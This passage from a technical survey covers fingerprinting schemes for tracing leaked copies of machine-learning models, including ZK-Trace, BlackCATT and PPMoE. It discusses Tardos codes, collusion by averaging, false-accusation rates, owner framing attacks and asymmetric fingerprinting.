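*ZK-Trace* (Karim, Raichur and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on uneven data from a different system, which marked classifiers that detect interference with satellite navigation. The experiments simulated ten monitoring stations that had unequal amounts of data and participated irregularly, and also included tests on CIFAR-10. The system correctly identified the source of all 160 single copies and traced 712 of 720 mixtures of two copies. It accused no innocent station, with the allowed risk of a false accusation set at one in a thousand per investigation.

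ZK-Trace avoids some of BlackCATT's difficulties by writing a two-label Tardos code into the scaling values of the batch-normalisation layers. The server adds this code only to the copy it issues, so the codes do not spread through shared updates. However, the owner needs the suspect model's weights to read the code, so the result is little evidence of whether trigger labels would survive under the same conditions.

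Karim and colleagues also tested distillation, in which a leaker trains a new network to imitate the old one. Distillation erased every mark in the weights. A second kind of mark, placed in the network's internal features, survived when the new network imitated those features but not when it imitated only the final outputs. The BlackCATT tests did not include distillation. Trigger labels may be vulnerable to it, because a leaker who does not know the triggers would not train the new network on them directly.

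### Copies of generative models

BlackCATT has been shown to work only for classifiers. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues suggest that the owner of a generative model could privately train a small classifier to assign each output one of a fixed set of labels, but they did not test this.

Averaging also defeats existing fingerprints in image generators. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that two users can easily merge their copies into a model whose fingerprint does not reliably match either of theirs. The paper proposes making merged copies work badly instead of tracing them. Federated learning cannot use this approach, because the server has to combine updates from different copies.

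*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) describes PPMoE, a system that applies Tardos-style codewords to language models. PPMoE is for vendors who give licensees the weights to run on their own computers. Such copies do leak, and the French company Mistral blamed one leak on an employee of an early customer.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. PPMoE assigns a secret trigger phrase to each position in the codeword and an adapter, a small set of weight changes, to each possible symbol at that position. When a prompt begins with the trigger phrase, the adapter steers the text towards experts that represent the symbol. The owner trains all the adapters once, then makes each licensee's copy by adding the adapters for the symbols in that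 licensee's codeword. Adding a new licensee therefore requires no further training, whereas BlackCATT trains every copy in every round.

Like BlackCATT, this method trains the marks to coexist, in this case so that many adapters can work in one model. The design also makes it easy to calculate how averaging affects the weights. When two colluders average their copies, the merged model keeps an adapter at full strength if they have the same symbol at that position, and contains both adapters at half strength if their symbols differ. The router may still respond unexpectedly to a half-strength adapter.

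In tests on five models, PPMoE identified the licensee with up to 100 percent accuracy from the weights and at least 98.8 percent from the model's outputs. The paper reports that PPMoE resists averaging by coalitions up to a size that depends on the codebook and the number of licensees. Identifying a licensee from outputs requires the probabilities of the next word or word fragment, which a suspect service may not reveal. The 98.8 percent accuracy also doesn't give the false accusation rate, because the remaining 1.2 percent could include both missed leakers and wrongly accused licensees.

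## From a score above the threshold to a finding of guilt

A score above the threshold is strong evidence that the suspect model's answers are connected with the accused user's labels. To conclude that this user leaked the model, the owner has to establish more:

- The owner fixed the triggers, biases and labels in advance and kept the labels secret.
- Nobody except the accused user had that copy.
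- The recorded answers came from the suspect model, and nobody had arranged them to match the user's labels.
- The owner did not frame the user.

### Why a rare error can account for most accusations

The false accusation rate is the chance that the owner accuses an innocent user. The chance that an accused user is innocent differs from this rate because it also depends on how many of the tested models are leaked copies.

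Suppose a company tests 10,000 online services that resemble its own, and ten of them run leaked copies. If it misses one leak in ten, it will correctly accuse someone in nine cases. In each investigation it allows a one in a thousand risk of accusing anyone innocent, the limit Karim and colleagues used for ZK-Trace. If the real risk is as high as that limit, it will also accuse about ten innocent users while testing the 9,990 unrelated services, so more than half of its accusations will be wrong.

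The general rule is

odds of a leak after an accusation = odds before × (1 − miss rate) / (risk of a false accusation per investigation).

In the example this is (1/999) × (0.9/0.001), or about 0.9. If half of the tested services ran leaked copies, the odds would be 900 to 1. The same score is therefore far more convincing when the owner already has other reasons to suspect the service. The Bernstein threshold usually keeps the real risk well below the limit, so the share of wrong accusations would be smaller than in the example.

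Mathematics cannot determine how small the risk of error has to be. Fontaine and Dami (2020), in *Protocole cryptographique pour la protection des droits d’auteur·e*, ask what error probability would make such evidence acceptable as proof, and treat this as an open legal question.

### Fixing the codebook in advance

*An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (Charpentier, Fontaine and colleagues, 2010) shows how easily an owner could frame someone under a two-label code by changing the biases after seeing the suspect model's answers. The owner picks a victim and repeatedly replaces the recorded bias at a random position in the code with a new draw from the same published distribution, until the victim's score passes the threshold. The false biases follow the right distribution, so a judge who examines only the biases will find nothing wrong.

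The attack works because an innocent user agrees with the leaked copy on many positions, about three quarters of them if the colluders used the random-member strategy. Most of these matches are on common labels and add little to the user's score under the true biases. Redrawing the biases makes many of those labels look rare, so matching them adds more. With a cutoff of 1/900, a match at a redrawn position adds 2.16 points on average and a mismatch subtracts 2.16, for a net gain of about 1.08 per position. In a code of 1,000 positions leaked by three colluders, each colluder scores about 212 on average, and the owner can raise an innocent user's score to that level by redrawing the biases at about 196 positions. In the simulation by Charpentier and colleagues, the attack required altering between 20 and 30 percent of the positions.

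The attack works only if the biases vary between draws. With ten labels and κ = 100, every new draw gives each label a probability close to 0.1, so the victim's score would hardly change. At κ = 0.5, the biases vary enough for the attack to work.

A commitment prevents such changes. Before distributing any copies, the owner computes a short cryptographic digest of the triggers, biases and codebook, and deposits it somewhere that records the date. The digest doesn't reveal their contents, but if any of them were changed later, they would no longer match it.

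A dated commitment does not stop an owner who cheats before making it. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies accusers who claim that a competitor's independently trained model is a stolen copy of theirs. The accuser alters images slightly so that most networks misclassify them in the same way, commits to these images as triggers, and waits for a competitor to train a model. Such claims succeeded against all five ownership schemes in the experiments and against the model behind Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service.

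A dishonest owner could use the same trick against a user, by choosing triggers that most networks label predictably and giving the victim those labels. The victim would then score highly whatever model the owner tested. As a safeguard, the owner could be made to commit to the triggers before a judge supplies the random numbers that determine the labels. *BlackCATT* cannot follow this order because it adjusts the triggers while the copies learn their labels. A judge could instead run the finished triggers on independently trained networks and check whether the accused user scores highly there too.

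### Who had the copy

Even a perfect trace identifies only a copy, and its user may have had nothing to do with the leak. Fontaine and Dami raise this objection for films and music. An intruder may have taken the file from the buyer's device, and no reliable method can prove that nobody broke in. They also doubt that it is fair to hold buyers responsible for the security of a device whose manufacturer leaves known flaws unrepaired, or to punish them for losing the device.

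If one leak in twenty comes from a copy stolen from an honest user, then about one correct trace in twenty leads to an honest user, however small the false accusation rate ε is. The owner can answer a claim of theft with access records, or rely on a licence that obliges users to store the copy securely and report any theft. Under such a licence, the owner would need to show only that the user was careless. Such terms are easier to justify for a hospital with its own computing staff than for someone who bought a film.

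The copy may also never have left its user's computers. Suppose user A runs a paid service on a licensed copy, and the suspect service secretly forwards every query to it. The answers will carry A's labels, and A's score will rise as if A had leaked the weights. A's logs could show whether this happened, since the owner's triggers would appear there at the time of the test.

An accusation identifies an account, and one person may hold several, so an owner who traces a leak to six accounts should not assume that six people conspired. If the accounts use false names, even a correct accusation does not identify the person responsible. One person with six accounts is also as hard to trace as a coalition of six, and with enough accounts could exceed the coalition size the code can resist. The obvious remedy is to check identities before issuing copies.

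### Whether the answers are genuine

The owner's record of an investigation is a list of labels, which a dishonest owner could invent. Someone else should therefore make the queries or repeat them. Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues allow for an independent verifier in *BlackCATT*, but the verifier needs the triggers, the biases and the codebook to compute the scores.

The operator of the suspect service may also falsify the answers, but can frame someone only by knowing both the triggers and that person's labels. An earlier case can reveal both. Suppose a court file lists 100 triggers and the labels of the accused user, A. Anyone with any copy of the network can now train it to give A's labels on those triggers, and the next investigation would show 100 matches with A. The owner therefore has to discard every disclosed trigger. To avoid disclosing the rest, the owner can make a separate commitment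 for each trigger and its labels, and open only those used in the case.

Investigations that lead to no accusation also use up triggers. Clearing an unrelated model took more than 200 queries on average in the 2023 tests, so four such investigations would use most of an owner's 1,000 triggers. New triggers only partly replace the used ones, because a copy that leaked before the owner introduced them was not trained on their labels.

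### Hiding part of the codeword from the owner

Commitments cannot stop an owner from leaking A's copy and blaming A, because the owner made that copy and can keep a duplicate. A company has little reason to give away its own product, but an employee with access to the copies might sell one.

Asymmetric fingerprinting deals with this by keeping the owner from learning the full codeword. *Communication Optimal Tardos-based Asymmetric Fingerprinting* (Kiayias, Leonardos et al., 2015) traces the idea to Pfitzmann and Schunter (1996). In the early schemes, buyers chose their own codewords. They can't do this with a Tardos code, because the labels have to follow biases that the buyer must not know.

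Charpentier and colleagues solved the problem for two labels with a kind of blind card draw:

1. For each position, the owner prepares N encrypted cards. If the bias is 0.3 and N is 100, 30 cards contain a 1 and 70 contain a 0. The owner publishes them in a directory that nobody can alter afterwards.
2. The buyer picks one card and obtains the key to that card only. The owner does not learn which card it was, and the buyer does not learn the bias.
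3. After drawing the whole codeword, the buyer reveals about half of it to the owner, without learning which half.
4. When a leak appears, the owner scores all buyers on the known halves and sends the list of suspects to a judge.
5. The judge collects the keys from both sides, recovers the true biases and the suspect's full codeword, and recomputes the score.

The owner cannot alter the biases afterwards and cannot make a copy that carries the hidden half of a buyer's codeword. The judge can ignore the half that the owner knew and decide using only the hidden half. Each half has to be long enough to identify a colluder by itself, so the code doubles in length. The judge must also be trustworthy. An owner who conspires with the colluders can still ruin the tracing by letting them choose their cards, but cannot incriminate an innocent buyer this way.

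Later work reduced the overhead and improved resistance to collusion. Kiayias and colleagues reduced the amount of data sent to nearly the size of the file. Bianchi, Piva and Shullani, in *Anticollusion solutions for asymmetric fingerprinting protocols based on client side embedding*, adapted Tardos codes to a system that embeds the mark on the buyer's side. According to *PSUM* (2017), all earlier asymmetric schemes needed complex cryptography, high bandwidth and heavy computation.

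Neural networks present a more basic obstacle. A film distributor can prepare two versions of every scene and use encrypted arithmetic to deliver one without knowing which, but the owner of a classifier makes each copy by training it on the user's labels, and ordinary training requires knowing them. The black-box schemes described so far therefore depend on an honest owner. *BlackCATT* explicitly assumes a trusted central server.

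### What ZK-Trace proves

ZK-Trace, the system for stations that monitor satellite navigation, separates establishing who a station is from establishing whose copy leaked. Each station keeps a secret and registers a public puzzle from which nobody can feasibly recover it. The station can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it knows the secret without revealing it. The proof applies to one exact model file, so nobody can reuse it for another. Each proof takes about 37 seconds and 0.6 megabytes.

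This credential shows only that someone holds a registered station's secret. It is not evidence of guilt or innocence, because a leaker and an honest user can both produce a valid proof. The system also derives a public 128-bit mark from each puzzle, which anyone can copy. When Karim and colleagues copied a victim's public mark into a model, it matched perfectly, but tracing with the secret Tardos code did not accuse the victim in any of ten trials.

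The evidence of a leak comes from that secret code. A commitment made at enrolment fixes each station's codeword, and the system rejected attempts to substitute another in all ten tests. For each accusation, a program issues a certificate that limits the risk of accusing an innocent station. The program takes the exponential average used in the proof of Bernstein's inequality, calculates it from the actual biases and recovered bits, and tracks every rounding error. A score above the threshold without a valid certificate counts only as a lead. All 880 certificates in the tests on single copies and mixtures of two were valid.

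A certificate proves its limit only if the recovered bits are independent of the innocent stations' codewords, which the program cannot check. The owner must also be honest, because an owner who knows a station's codeword can embed it in another copy. The system cannot distinguish a leak by the server from a leak by the station that received the same copy, and it does not cover stations that share their credentials.

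Karim and colleagues also prove that, for two colluders and a 512-bit code, the miss rate is at most 0.96 percent if random errors flip 4 percent of the bits. The real mixtures were noisier. Where both copies had the same bit, the mixture had the wrong one 11 percent of the time for the satellite data and 14 percent for CIFAR-10. The proof therefore does not explain the high success rate on these mixtures, which is an experimental result.

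The system performed worse outside the conditions it was designed for. With three colluders, the 512-bit code traced 95 percent of coalitions on satellite data and 75 percent on CIFAR-10. With eight, it traced 15 percent on satellite data and none on CIFAR-10, though it still accused no innocent station. In a simulation of differences between receivers, the system traced the leaker in all 100 trials, but its success at naming only the leaker fell towards chance.

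### From one colluder to the rest

Identifying one member of a coalition is often enough for the owner to end that user's licence, start legal proceedings and demand the suspect model's weights. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise defines security against collusion as identifying at least one member. Its scheme plants secret question-and-answer pairs in language models, including each pair in each copy with a fixed probability. Against three colluders, detection was nearly perfect with more than 2,048 pairs in total and a probability of 0.243, which puts about 500 pairs in each copy.

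If the owner obtains the weights, a white-box mark can expose the other members. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González gave each user a direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions, with all the directions at right angles to one another. A secret random matrix D converts the 73,728 weights w of the third layer into a point in this space. The projection for user j,

r_j = (wᵀD s_j) / ‖wᵀD‖,

measures how closely that point lines up with the user's direction s_j. It is 1 for perfect alignment and 0 for none. Training adds the penalty e^(−r_j), which turns user j's copy towards s_j.

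If c colluders average their copies with equal weight, the averaged mark has a component of 1/c along each colluder's direction. Because the directions are at right angles, the mark's total length is √(c × 1/c²) = 1/√c. Dividing by this length gives each colluder an expected projection of 1/√c and everyone else a projection of 0. The expected projection for each colluder is 0.71 when there are two and 0.41 when there are six.

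Pruning weakens the projections but did not prevent anyone from being identified in the tests. In the 2024 federated experiment, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González merged six copies and then pruned the result. Using a threshold of 0.11, set to avoid false accusations, they identified all six members in each of 500 coalitions. This also held for the plain training method under which the triggers had failed to expose any coalition of six.

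The threshold of 0.11 came from the experiment and has no proven error rate. For a network unrelated to the owner's, a user's projection has a standard deviation of about 1/√1,000, or 0.032. Each user then has about a one in 4,000 chance of exceeding 0.11, and the chance that at least one of 100 users does is roughly 2.5 percent. A threshold of 0.15 would reduce the risk per user to about one in a million and still be far below the 0.41 expected for six colluders without pruning.

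A colluder can hide more easily by contributing less. If two users mix their copies nine to one, their expected projections are 0.99 and 0.11. The smaller contributor's score is right at the experimental threshold and would usually fall below the safer threshold of 0.15.
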